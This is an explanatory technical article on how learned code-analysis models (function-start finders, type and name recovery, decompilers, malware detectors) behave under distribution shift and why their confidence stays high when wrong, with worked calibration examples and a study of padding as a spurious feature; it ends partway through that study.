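# How code-analysis models behave on unfamiliar languages, compilers and malware, and why they stay confident when wrong

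## What code-analysis models infer, and how shift and confidence are measured

A code-analysis model is a learned model that infers the structure or meaning of a program from its source or machine code. Security analysts mostly use one when they have no source code, for example to find out what a piece of malware does, or whether a router's firmware still contains a flaw that the supplier fixed years ago. The field is young. *SoK* (2026), a survey of learned models for compiled programs, counts 246 papers from 2015 to July 2026, beginning with an early neural network for finding functions.

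Those papers use a fairly narrow range of code. In the survey's count, x86 processors make up about 74% of the architectures the papers report, and GCC and Clang make up about 88% of the compilers. The most common software package is coreutils, a set of basic command-line tools. Programs in real use are far more varied, and a model will often be less accurate on them. That loss of accuracy is much more tolerable if the model's confidence drops too.

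### What compilation throws away

Take a C function that adds up an array of whole numbers:

```c
int sum_array(int *values, int count) {
    int total = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < count; i++)
        total += values[i];
    return total;
}
```

Stanford Computer Science's *Introduction to Assembly* shows this function, with different variable names, compiled by GCC into 28 bytes of machine code for x86-64, the instruction set of most desktop processors. The different names don't affect the bytes. In the table, names such as eax and edx refer to registers, which are storage slots inside the processor.

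| Bytes | Effect |
|---|---|
| b8 00 00 00 00 | put 0 in eax (this was `i`) |
| ba 00 00 00 00 | put 0 in edx (this was `total`) |
| 39 f0 | compare eax with esi (this was `count`) |
| 7d 0b | if eax is not smaller, jump to the last two instructions |
| 48 63 c8 | widen eax to 64 bits and put it in rcx |
| 03 14 8f | add to edx the number stored at rdi + 4 × rcx |
| 83 c0 01 | add 1 to eax |
| eb f1 | jump back to the comparison |
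| 89 d0 | copy edx to eax, where the caller looks for the result |
| c3 | return |

The variable names are gone, but some type information remains. The conditional jump is the kind that compilers use for signed numbers, so `count` was probably an `int`. The array elements are four bytes apart, but addition works the same way on signed and unsigned numbers, so the array could have held either `int` or `unsigned int`.

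The function's own name is stored elsewhere in the file, in a symbol table. According to *SK2Decompile* (2025), such a table holds the names and addresses of functions and global variables, and optional debug information maps machine code back to source lines, variable names and data structures. Yang, Luo and Li (2026) note in *Behavioral Containment* that deployed binaries commonly lack the symbol table. In such a stripped binary, nothing marks the byte b8 as the start of a function, since an instruction that puts zero in a register can occur anywhere. Some other builds do mark the start. In the course notes *COMS 4995 Advanced Systems Programming*, the machine code of a similar summing program opens with f3 0f 1e fa and then 55. A model that had learned to look for those bytes would not find them in the Stanford build.

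A compiler may copy the body of `sum_array` into whatever function calls it, an optimization called inlining. The copied code then has no function boundary of its own, and one function in the binary holds code from several functions in the source.

A decompiler, a program that turns machine code back into readable source-like code, can undo some of this. For the stripped version of `sum_array`, a conventional decompiler such as Ghidra would produce C-like text (pseudo-C) roughly like this:

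```c
int FUN_00401136(long param_1, int param_2) {
    int iVar1 = 0, iVar2 = 0;
    while (iVar1 < param_2) {
        iVar2 = iVar2 + *(int *)(param_1 + (long)iVar1 * 4);
        iVar1 = iVar1 + 1;
    }
    return iVar2;
}
```

The decompiler gets the arithmetic right but uses placeholder names, and it does worse with richer types. *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* (Chen, Lacomis and colleagues, 2021) describes a structure for a point in the plane, with members `x` and `y`, which the decompiler shows as an array of two numbers. It also describes a three-byte array that the compiler followed with one unused byte to keep the next variable aligned. From the binary alone, a decompiler cannot tell this padded array from a four-byte array.

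### The tasks

Most of the work on code-analysis models goes into recovering what compilation removed, or into reaching a verdict without it.

- Finding function starts. The model receives the raw bytes of a stripped binary and marks those at which a function begins, here the byte at address 401136. Decompilers work function by function, so a missed start spoils everything after it.
- Recovering names and types. Won, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *REBENCH*, a benchmark for this work, define name recovery as predicting meaningful names for functions, arguments and variables, and type inference as identifying the data types of variables, arguments and return values. A good model would replace `FUN_00401136` with `sum_array`, or something close to it, and `param_2` with `count`.
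- Decompiling. A conventional decompiler proceeds by hand-built stages. Abusabha and Hwang (2026), in *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era*, date the neural alternative to 2018, when researchers first treated decompilation as translation from machine instructions to source. Other models start from pseudo-C and tidy it up.
- Matching functions. Given two functions, the model scores how likely they are to do the same thing. One of the two may be source code and the other machine code, or both may be machine code from different compilers. Analysts use the scores to look for copies of a function with a known vulnerability.
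- Detecting malware. The model labels a file malicious or benign, or assigns it to a malware family, a group of malicious programs descended from common code.

*SoK* covers 41 papers on malware detection, 37 each on malware families and function matching, and 12 on decompilation. Other models read source code directly, for example to flag vulnerable functions.

### How code can be unfamiliar

The most common source of trouble is the toolchain (the compiler, its version and its settings), because two toolchains can turn the same source code into quite different instructions. A new instruction set changes the machine language. The source language may also be new, as when a decompiler trained on C is given a binary compiled from Rust or Go. Even when all of these stay the same, a new project uses different names and types. *CodeS* (2022), a dataset of source code built to test such changes,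 separates differences in the task, the programmer and the time of writing, as well as in two properties of the model's input, token frequency and the shape of the syntax tree. New malware families also appear, and malware writers alter code deliberately, for example through obfuscation, which makes a program harder to analyse without changing its behaviour.

Distribution shift is a change in the joint distribution of an input *x* (such as a function or file) and its label *y* (such as a type or "malicious"). Statisticians distinguish three standard kinds by what has changed in that distribution.

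Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(*x*), while P(*y* | *x*) stays the same. *Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Android apps calling certain system functions more or less often over the years.

Label shift is a change in the class frequencies, P(*y*), while each class looks the same as before. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) produces it artificially in a collection of Android apps where malware is rare, by making the test set 80% malware.

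Concept shift is a change in P(*y* | *x*), the relation between input and label. Barbero and colleagues describe a new malware family whose input features are identical to those of benign apps. The same input now needs a different label, and even careful analysis of the old data could not have revealed this change.

Real changes mix the three kinds of shift. Barbero and colleagues say it can be extremely difficult to work out how much error each one causes. Security papers often call all three "concept drift".

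### Scoring the answers

Suppose a detector flags some files as malware. True positives (TP) are flagged files that are malicious, false positives (FP) are flagged files that are benign, and false negatives (FN) are malicious files that it missed. Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

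F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. It also depends on class frequencies, so label shift can change it even when the detector's error rates stay the same. If a detector catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of benign files, then among 1,000 files of which 100 are malicious, it flags 90 correctly and 45 wrongly, for an F1 of 0.77. If 800 are malicious, it flags 720 correctly and 10 wrongly, and F1 rises to 0.94.

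Scores for predicted names are comparable across papers only if the papers use comparable rules for what counts as a hit. Won and colleagues split names into words and accept synonyms. If the true name is `extract_trim_name` and the model proposes `get_file_name`, they count two hits and one miss, which gives precision 1.0, recall 0.66 and F1 0.8. A stricter rule would also count "file" as a false positive, which would lower F1 to 0.67.

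AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) scores a ranking instead of a set of decisions. It is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half. With *P* the set of positive cases, *N* the negative ones and *r* the scores, *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) writes it as

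$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{|P||N|}\sum_{i\in P}\sum_{j\in N}\Big(\mathbf 1[r_i>r_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[r_i=r_j]\Big).$$

A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. *PredictaBoard* (2025) points out that the ratio of positives to negatives doesn't affect these values, so AUROC would not have changed in the example above. Researchers use AUROC in two ways that are easy to confuse. In one, the positives are malicious files, and AUROC measures how well a detector separates them from other files. In the other, the positives are the model's correct answers and the score is its confidence, so AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

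### Scoring the confidence

Confidence is the probability that a model assigns to its own answer. For each variable, DIRTY, the type-recovery model of Chen and colleagues, computes a score for every type in a fixed library of 48,888. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the highest would be the confidence. The probabilities add up to one even when the true type is missing from the library, which suggests one reason why confidence can stay high on unfamiliar code.

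A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with how often it is right: of all the answers given with confidence 0.8, 80% should be correct. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, a study of calibration in code models, state the condition for a predicted label *ŷ* with confidence *c* as

$$\Pr(\hat y=y\mid c=p)=p\quad\text{for every } p\in[0,1].$$

No finite test set has enough answers at exactly 0.8 to check this, so researchers sort *n* predictions into *M* groups of similar confidence, *B*₁ to *B*<sub>M</sub>, and average the gap between accuracy and mean confidence. The result is the expected calibration error:

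$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Here are ten invented predictions of variable types, six of them right.

| Confidence of each prediction | Right | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap | Gap × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 ✓, 0.96 ✓, 0.94 ✗, 0.92 ✓ | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.080 |
| 0.78 ✗, 0.75 ✓, 0.72 ✗ | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.125 |
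| 0.58 ✓, 0.55 ✗, 0.52 ✓ | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.035 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.24, so confidence differs from accuracy by 24 percentage points on average. The ECE depends on how the predictions are grouped. With all ten in a single group, mean confidence is 0.77, accuracy is 0.60, and the ECE is only 0.17, because the third row's underconfidence now cancels some of the overconfidence elsewhere.

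The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence *c<sub>i</sub>* and the outcome *o<sub>i</sub>*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-o_i)^2.$$

Lower scores are better. The ten predictions score 0.28, slightly worse than the 0.25 a model would get by giving every prediction a confidence of 0.5. But a high score can come from either badly scaled confidence or frequent errors, and the score doesn't separate the two.

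### Calibration and ranking

Suppose two hypothetical models each guess the types of another ten variables and get five right. Model A has confidence 0.99 in every right answer and 0.95 in every wrong one. Its mean confidence is 0.97 and its accuracy is 0.50, so with all ten answers in one group its ECE is 0.47, which is very poor. Yet its AUROC is 1, because every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. A user who knew to discard answers with confidence below 0.97 would remove all the errors. Model B has confidence 0.5 in all ten answers. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

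Both patterns occur in practice. Rathnasuriya and Yang found vulnerability detectors whose confidence scores were badly scaled but still useful for ranking their errors. In *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026), a comparison of general-purpose classifiers, support vector machines had nearly the best calibration but ranked around fifteenth or lower on AUROC.

Model A's fault is easier to repair than Model B's. AUROC depends only on order, so a correction that stretches or squeezes the confidence scale without reordering it or creating ties leaves AUROC unchanged, though it may greatly improve ECE and the Brier score. Model A needs only this correction, while Model B needs new information about the code, either from better training or from some signal other than its confidence.

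### Declining to answer

A common use of confidence is selective classification, in which a model answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold *t* and passes everything else to a person. In malware work the usual name is classification with rejection, and the rejected files go into quarantine until an analyst can look at them. Two numbers describe the result:

$$\text{coverage}(t)=\frac{\#\{i: c_i\ge t\}}{n},\qquad \text{risk}(t)=\frac{\#\{i: c_i\ge t \text{ and answer } i \text{ is wrong}\}}{\#\{i: c_i\ge t\}}.$$

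The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold falls. For the ten predictions in the table, a threshold of 0.95 accepts two answers, both right, so coverage is 20% and risk is zero. At 0.90, coverage is 40% and risk is 25%. At 0.70, coverage is 70% and risk is 43%. With no threshold, coverage is 100% and risk is 40%. A perfect ranking would have kept risk at zero up to 60% coverage, since six of the ten answers are right. Some authors, including Rathnasuriya and Yang, present the same information by plotting accuracy against the share of answers rejected.

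The curve depends only on how confidence ranks the predictions. Calibration matters when someone chooses the threshold, because "accept at 0.9" implies something about the error rate only if confidence is calibrated. Even then, an average error rate can hide the more serious errors, since passing a vulnerable function as safe is usually worse than raising a false alarm. Developers also choose the threshold using data they already have, so it may let through many more errors under shift.

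### Why fluent code is not a confidence

All of these measures need a number attached to each answer, but a model that writes decompiled code usually gives its user only the code. Won and colleagues show the output of CodeLlama, an open language model for code, on a small program that reads two integers and prints their sum. The output reads well, but it declares the integer argument of `main` as `char count` and calls the sum `index`. Nothing in the output distinguishes the wrong type from the four correct ones.

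Such a model internally computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that it writes. Multiplying these gives the probability of that exact text. This probability shrinks as the function gets longer, and it is split among versions that differ only in whether a variable is called `total` or `sum`. An analyst instead wants the probability that the code behaves as the binary does. Rathnasuriya and Yang kept to classification partly because uncertainty, and even correctness, is much harder to define for generated code.

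Researchers can score generated code by its similarity to the original, but textual similarity is a weak guide to meaning. *SoK* cites code summaries that preserved the meaning but scored zero on BLEU, a standard measure of word overlap. A stricter test is to compile the output and check that the new program does what the old one did. Output from conventional decompilers often doesn't compile, and *Refining Decompiled C Code with Large Language Models* (2023) cites a finding that experienced analysts needed between 90 minutes and 8 hours to repair the errors. These checks need the original source or a set of tests, and an analyst with an unknown stripped binary generally has neither.

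## Why a model can stay confident on code unlike its training data

At least five separate causes can stop a model's confidence from falling as it should when its input becomes less familiar. Researchers have studied most of them in image classifiers, so it matters how well each carries over to code.

### A closed list of answers

Softmax gives a label *k* with score *z<sub>k</sub>* the probability

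$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_r e^{z_r}}.$$

Since these probabilities add up to one, a detector trained on three malware families, say Ramnit, Neshta and Adposhel, has to divide its whole probability among those three. It does this even when a file belongs to a fourth family, so whichever family it names for that file will be wrong.

This alone doesn't make the model confident. The detector could give each family a probability of one third, and DIRTY, the type-recovery model with 48,888 types, could give each type about 0.002%. But softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Suppose a Ramnit file scores 9 for Ramnit and 3 for each of the other families, while an unfamiliar file scores 1 for Ramnit and −5 for each of the others. The unfamiliar file fits every family much less well, but Ramnit still leads by 6, so the model's confidence in Ramnit is 99.5% for both files.

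One safeguard is to treat a file as unknown when no family's probability reaches a threshold. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2023), whose *CNS-Net* is a method for recognizing new malware families, argue that this works well for images but may not for malware. Malware families resemble one another more than image classes do, so a new family is likely to overlap with a known one and get a high probability of belonging to it.

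A confidence threshold can also fail to reject unfamiliar images. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. They then gave it photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of those classes. Mean confidence was 0.95 on CIFAR-10's test images and 0.80 on the house numbers. A threshold low enough to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 images also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

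DNA is a closer parallel to machine code, since both are sequences of discrete symbols. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on DNA from ten classes of bacteria. The classifiers were about 80% accurate on those classes. When the researchers mixed in DNA from 60 other classes, even the best method tested was right less than 65% of the time on answers with a confidence of at least 0.9.

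### Training after accuracy has levelled off

Most classifiers learn by minimizing log loss, which for one example is −log *p<sub>y</sub>*, where *p<sub>y</sub>* is the probability given to the true label. If there are two labels and the true one leads by a score gap *g*, the loss is

$$\ell(g)=\log\left(1+e^{-g}\right).$$

The loss keeps falling as the gap *g* grows and never reaches zero. A network that already gets every training example right can therefore lower its loss further by widening the gaps. For instance, doubling all the weights in its last layer widens the gaps without changing any of its answers.

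Wide gaps can raise the average loss on new data, where some answers are wrong. For example, a detector might be right on all its training files and 80% of new ones, with the same gap on every file. Widening the gap from 3 to 6 would cut its training loss from 0.049 to 0.002 but raise its average loss on new files from 0.65 to 1.20. The loss on new files would be lowest at a gap of 1.39, which gives 80% confidence, matching the detector's accuracy on those files. Log loss therefore rewards calibration when the examples include a realistic share that the network gets wrong, but a training set it has fitted perfectly includes none.

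*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports this in a 110-layer image classifier. Late in training, its log loss on test images got worse while its test error fell from 29% to 27%. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s. The problem also occurred with text, where a network that sorted newsgroup posts by topic had an ECE of 8.0%.

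In the researchers' experiments, ECE grew with a network's depth and width and shrank with more weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. They did not claim to have shown causation, and the networks they tested are now old.

All these measurements used test data from the same source as the training data, so they help explain why a model might be overconfident before any shift, but not why its confidence stays high afterwards. Wide gaps contribute to that too, because when a gap is already wide, changing it has little effect on the softmax confidence. If unfamiliar code shrinks a gap from 9 to 6, the model's confidence drops only from 99.99% to 99.75%.

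### Scores that grow with distance from the training data

Hein and colleagues proved that for a large class of networks, those made of linear operations and ReLU units, confidence approaches 100% as an input moves farther from the training data. A ReLU unit passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise.

The proof starts from the fact that each unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the network is a linear function plus a constant, *f*(*x*) = *Vx* + *a*. The points where units switch divide the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own *V* and *a*.

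Now take an input *x* and multiply it by a growing number *α*, so that it moves outward in a straight line. The regions are convex, which means that the line cannot leave a region and come back to it later. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, the gap between the leading label *k* and any other label *l* is

$$f_k(\alpha x)-f_l(\alpha x)=\alpha\,(v_k-v_l)\cdot x+(a_k-a_l),$$

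where *v<sub>k</sub>* is the row of *V* that belongs to label *k*. The first term is positive and grows in proportion to *α*, while the second stays fixed. Confidence in *k* is

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k}e^{-(f_k-f_l)}},$$

and it approaches 1 as every gap grows. With two labels and no constant term, a gap of 3 gives a confidence of 95.3%. At twice the distance the gap is 6 and confidence is 99.75%.

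The theorem holds for almost every direction if no two labels have identical rows in a region, and identical rows are very unlikely in a normally trained network. It doesn't hold for radial basis function networks, which Hein and colleagues also considered. In these networks, scores depend on how close an input is to stored training examples. Far from all of those examples, every score approaches zero, and the network divides its probability almost evenly among the labels.

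In a test of the theorem, they multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. The scaled images usually contained impossible pixel values, but when they clipped these to the valid range, confidence was still above 95% on more than 98% of the images.

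The theorem doesn't strictly apply to images, as the paper notes, because pixel values have a maximum. It fits code even more loosely. A byte has 256 possible values, and a language model looks up a fixed list of learned numbers for each token, so neither input can be scaled up without limit. Unfamiliar code is mostly a new arrangement of familiar symbols, which the proof doesn't cover. The theorem fits better for a malware detector that takes raw file sizes or counts as inputs, because these have no upper limit.

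Transformers, the design behind most language models, also differ from the theorem's networks because they normally include layer normalization, which rescales the values inside a network to a standard mean and spread. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that in infinitely wide networks that predict a number, a single such layer keeps the prediction (averaged over random starting weights) within a fixed bound, however far away the input is. Without the layer, some training sets make this average prediction grow without limit. Small real networks behaved similarly. Outside the training data, predictions from networks without the layer continued along a straight line, while predictions from networks with it soon levelled off.

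A bounded score can still produce high confidence. If the gap between two classes' scores stops growing at 6, confidence stays at 99.75% for every input beyond that point. So the theorem gives no reason to expect a transformer's confidence to rise as code becomes less familiar, nor does layer normalization give a reason to expect it to fall.

### Misleading features that are still present

A spurious feature is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has no necessary link to that answer. Suppose 99% of the files from a certain compiler in a training collection are malicious, only because of where someone gathered the files. A detector could learn to recognize the compiler and label its files malicious with 99% confidence. It would be well calibrated on test files from the same collection.

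Now a company whose own programmers use that compiler installs the detector. Only 5% of the files built with it there are malicious, but the detector's confidence is still 99% because the files have the same feature that led to it before. This is an example of concept shift, and a separate check for unusual inputs would not help because the files look just like those in the training collection.

A formula from Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration*, makes the point more exact. A typical classifier first turns its input into a list of numbers, the feature vector **f**, and then compares this with a weight vector **w**<sub>j</sub> for each of *M* labels. The lead of the top score over the average score is

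$$\max_j z_j-\frac1M\sum_i z_i=\|\mathbf f\|\left(\max_j\|\mathbf w_j\|\cos\phi_j-\frac1M\sum_i\|\mathbf w_i\|\cos\phi_i\right),$$

where *ϕ<sub>j</sub>* is the angle between **f** and **w**<sub>j</sub>. The larger this lead, the further the prediction is from an even spread over the labels. Tian and colleagues expect that a change of style, such as added noise, will shorten the feature vector, and that a change of meaning will make its direction less clear. Either would lower confidence. But if a network has learned to look for a spurious feature, an input that contains it can have a long feature vector that points clearly at the wrong label.

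A model may also be confidently wrong when a spurious feature it relied on is missing. For example, only some toolchains put the bytes f3 0f 1e fa at the start of a function. A model that relied on those bytes could be highly confident that a program without them contains no function starts, because with only two labels, a lack of evidence for one counts as evidence for the other.

The mechanism is simple, but it takes experiments to find out how often code-analysis models depend on such features. The next section covers one such experiment, on the padding between functions.

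### Class frequencies that differ from training

Even a perfectly calibrated detector becomes miscalibrated if malware is rarer in use than it was in training. Suppose half of the training files were malware, and a certain pattern appears in 9% of malicious files and 1% of benign ones. Among 1,000 training files of each kind, 90 malicious and 10 benign files have the pattern, so the detector correctly learns to give such files a 90% probability of being malware.

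The detector is then used where 10% of files are malware. Of 10,000 files, 1,000 are malicious and 9,000 are benign, so the pattern appears in 90 malicious files and 90 benign ones. The detector still assigns a 90% probability of malware to files with the pattern, but the correct figure is 50%.

In general, if malware made up a share *π* of the training files and makes up *π*′ now, a probability *p* should become

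$$p'=\frac{p\,\dfrac{\pi'}{\pi}}{p\,\dfrac{\pi'}{\pi}+(1-p)\,\dfrac{1-\pi'}{1-\pi}}.$$

The table applies this to a detector trained on half malware.

| Share of malware in use | Correct figure when the detector says 90% | Correct figure when it says 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 10% | 50% | 91.7% |
| 1% | 8.3% | 50% |

The detector can be overconfident or underconfident. It is underconfident when malware is more common than it was in training. Its AUROC stays the same because the formula never reverses the order of two probabilities.

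This calculation holds for any classifier, including neural networks, and for code as much as for images. It assumes pure label shift and requires knowing or estimating the new share of malware.

### How calibration changes as the shift grows

Ovadia and colleagues tested how calibration responds to shifts of increasing size by distorting test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. They also tested a model that predicts clicks on online advertisements, giving each categorical input a chosen probability of being replaced by a random token. This is perhaps the closest of their tests to code with unfamiliar names.

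Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the shift grew, with each of several methods for estimating uncertainty. The table gives the ECE of an ordinary network across the shifted test sets.

| Test | ECE at the 25th percentile | Median | ECE at the 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| ImageNet photographs (1,000 classes) | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
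| Advertisement clicks | 0.041 | 0.097 | 0.135 |

On a quarter of the distorted CIFAR-10 sets, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 29 percentage points or more. Good calibration on familiar data usually did not carry over to shifted data. In the advertisement test, worsening calibration accounted for most of the rise in the Brier score.

Confidence often fell in these experiments. With text, for example, most methods were least certain about material from an entirely different source. But confidence tended to fall by less than accuracy did.

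### Newer image models

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) complicates this picture. It compared 180 image models from 16 families and found that some of the newest were among both the most accurate and the best calibrated. These included Vision Transformers, which apply to images a design first made for language. These newer models' calibration still worsened as the test images grew less like the training data, but more slowly than that of older models. Larger models were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on familiar images, but better calibrated on strongly distorted ones.

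*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that still newer models tend to be underconfident on familiar images. One of them, ConvNeXt, had 86.2% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer had 81.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.038. On a new set of photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones.

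Much of the fall in ECE under shift happens because these models start out underconfident, not because they are immune to shift. Suppose a model is right 86% of the time with a mean confidence of 77%, and a shift lowers its accuracy to 75% and its confidence to 72%. The gap shrinks from nine points to three, even though confidence fell by less than half as much as accuracy. Hekler and colleagues found that shift generally raised confidence relative to accuracy in both new and old models, though only slightly in the new ones.

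Minderer and colleagues had already noticed the same effect in one underconfident model family. After they rescaled its confidence to suit familiar images, its calibration error rose as the images shifted further from those, as in every other family. They concluded that an underconfident model is simply biased towards confidence levels that suit heavily shifted images.

The two research teams suspected different reasons for the newer models' robustness. Minderer and colleagues suspected the architecture, because training one design on up to 300 times as many images before the final task had no consistent effect on its calibration. Hekler and colleagues suspected the training, particularly the huge number of similar images the models had already been trained on. They adapted several models to a set of 10,015 photographs of skin lesions and then distorted the test photographs. This time, calibration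 error rose along with classification error in every architecture, including ConvNeXt. That is fairly strong evidence that architecture alone does not protect a model, although it doesn't show which part of the training did.

Applying these image results to code takes some guesswork. A model trained on a vast amount of source code and used on a popular language may be in a similar position to the newer models on ImageNet. A malware detector or type predictor adapted to a few thousand binaries seems closer to the skin-lesion case, in which the older pattern returned. Neither the overconfidence of image classifiers in 2017 nor the lower confidence of newer ones is enough to establish whether a particular code-analysis model is overconfident.

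The newer results also cover only some of the causes. In these tests, the correct label was always one the model could choose, and the distortions didn't change which label was correct. A cautious model will still label a new malware family as one it knows, and it can still rely on a spurious feature. If its malware probabilities are accurate when half the files are malware, they will be too high when only a tenth are.

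## Finding where functions start in a binary

Some of the clearest evidence that code-analysis models can depend on a spurious feature comes from finding function starts, where the feature is the padding that compilers put between functions. Compilers often start each function at an address that is a multiple of 16, as Intel's optimization manual advises, and fill the gap after the previous function with bytes that the processor never executes. On Windows the padding byte is usually cc, and another common choice is 90.

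If a compiler aligned the 28-byte function `sum_array` in this way and placed another function after it, the binary would contain something like this:

```
b8 00 00 00 00 ba ... 89 d0 c3   cc cc cc cc   55 48 89 e5 ...
```

A detector should mark only b8 and 55 as function starts. It can't always rely on padding to find them. The real `sum_array` began at hexadecimal address 401136, which isn't a multiple of 16 because it doesn't end in 0.

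Few of the bytes in a binary are function starts, so accuracy is a misleading measure of a detector. *Padding Matters* (Springer, Schmitz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 24-byte program with two function starts. A detector that finds one of them and wrongly marks one other byte is right about 92% of the bytes, but its F1 score is only 50%.

### How the learned tools work

ByteWeight, which Bao and colleagues introduced in 2014, stores byte sequences in a prefix tree, where sequences that begin with the same bytes share a branch. Each node has a weight, the probability that the sequence up to that point begins a function. If the byte 55 occurs 1,000 times in the training code, 600 of them at the start of a function, its node gets a weight of 0.6. If the longer sequence 55 48 89 e5 occurs 500 times, 490 of them at the start of a function, its last node gets a weight of 0.98. ByteWeight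 in effect generates signatures automatically, but like hand-written signatures, they have to be redone for each compiler and instruction set.

A year later Shin and colleagues replaced the tree with a bidirectional recurrent neural network. It processes 1,000 bytes at a time in both directions, so its score for a byte can depend on the bytes before it, such as the padding in front of a function, as well as the bytes after it.

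*XDA* (2020) adds a training stage that needs no labels, in which a transformer learns to predict randomly hidden bytes of machine code from the bytes around them. To do this well, the model has to learn regularities, such as that an instruction reserving memory at the start of a function is paired with one releasing it at the end. It then trains more briefly on labelled code to mark each byte as a function start, a function end or neither.

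DeepDi (Yu, Qu and colleagues, *DEEPDI*, 2022) works on instructions instead of bytes. Since nothing marks where an instruction begins, DeepDi decodes one starting at every byte. From the first byte of `sum_array` it would get "put 0 in eax", and from the second a valid but meaningless instruction that adds a number to memory. It links these candidates in a graph with three kinds of connection, for instructions that can follow, precede or overlap each other. A neural network passes information along the connections and estimates the probability that each candidate is real.

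DeepDi then looks for function starts among the instructions it has accepted. It discards padding and any instruction the program can reach by continuing from the previous one or by a conditional jump. It assumes that the target of every call instruction is a function start. A small classifier examines each remaining candidate along with the three instructions before it and the three after it. The main network and this classifier together have about 50,000 parameters, compared with 87 million in XDA.

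*DISA* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also decodes an instruction at every position but doesn't build a graph. It feeds 512 candidates at a time to a transformer, which learns which ones are relevant to each other. A final softmax gives each candidate a probability of being a function start.

### Copied functions and faulty labels

Early scores for this task were very high, partly because researchers tested models on functions that were also in the training data, since many programs contain the same library code. As Springer and colleagues recount, Koo and colleagues examined the Linux part of the ByteWeight collection, which later work reused heavily. They blanked out constants and the targets of calls and jumps, so that copies of a function at different addresses would count as one. Only about 17,600 of the 146,000 functions (12%) were distinct.

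A model can do well on such a collection by memorizing it. *XDA* cites a finding by Andriesse and colleagues that ByteWeight's F1 fell from 97% to 65% without this overlap. In *XDA*'s own experiments, the recurrent network's score rose with the amount of overlap.

Springer and colleagues found a different problem in XDA's published code. When they ran the published model on 68 Windows programs, its F1 for whole functions was 82.7%, compared with 99.4% in the original paper, probably because of how the training data was labeled. In the ByteWeight collection, the "end" of a function is the first byte after it. If another function follows immediately, that byte is both an end and a start, but XDA allows only one label per byte, and the published code kept "end". The training data therefore had no labeled start directly after another function.

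Springer and colleagues moved the "end" label to the function's last byte and repeated the second stage of training, which raised F1 to 93.7%. When they instead scored the old model against labels with the same fault, it reached 97.8%, close to the published figure.

### The padding experiment

For their main study, Springer and colleagues built FuncPEval, a test set with 1,092,820 known function starts. Nearly all of them come from the core library of the Chromium browser, which Google had compiled with Clang for 32-bit and 64-bit Windows. The rest come from Conti, a ransomware program whose source code leaked in 2022. The researchers compiled it themselves, so they knew where its functions began.

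The tests covered five rule-based tools and three learned ones: DeepDi, XDA and a new version of Shin and colleagues' network. The new version was trained on 17 programs built with older Microsoft compilers. 64-bit Chromium shared only 95 identical functions with those programs, so copied functions were not a concern.

Every tool was useful on the unmodified files. IDA Pro, a commercial rule-based disassembler, had the highest F1 on 64-bit Chromium at 98.4%, followed by DeepDi at 97.0%. DeepDi took 16 seconds with a graphics card, while IDA took about eight or nine hours. The recurrent network had scored 98.5% in cross-validation on its own collection but fell to 84.7% on Chromium, mostly because it missed functions.

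The researchers had information about the opening instructions of about 354,000 of the functions that the network correctly found in Chromium. Only 39% of those openings also occurred in the training data, even after blanking out constants and targets, so the network was evidently using something other than the opening instructions to find many functions. Padding was the obvious candidate.

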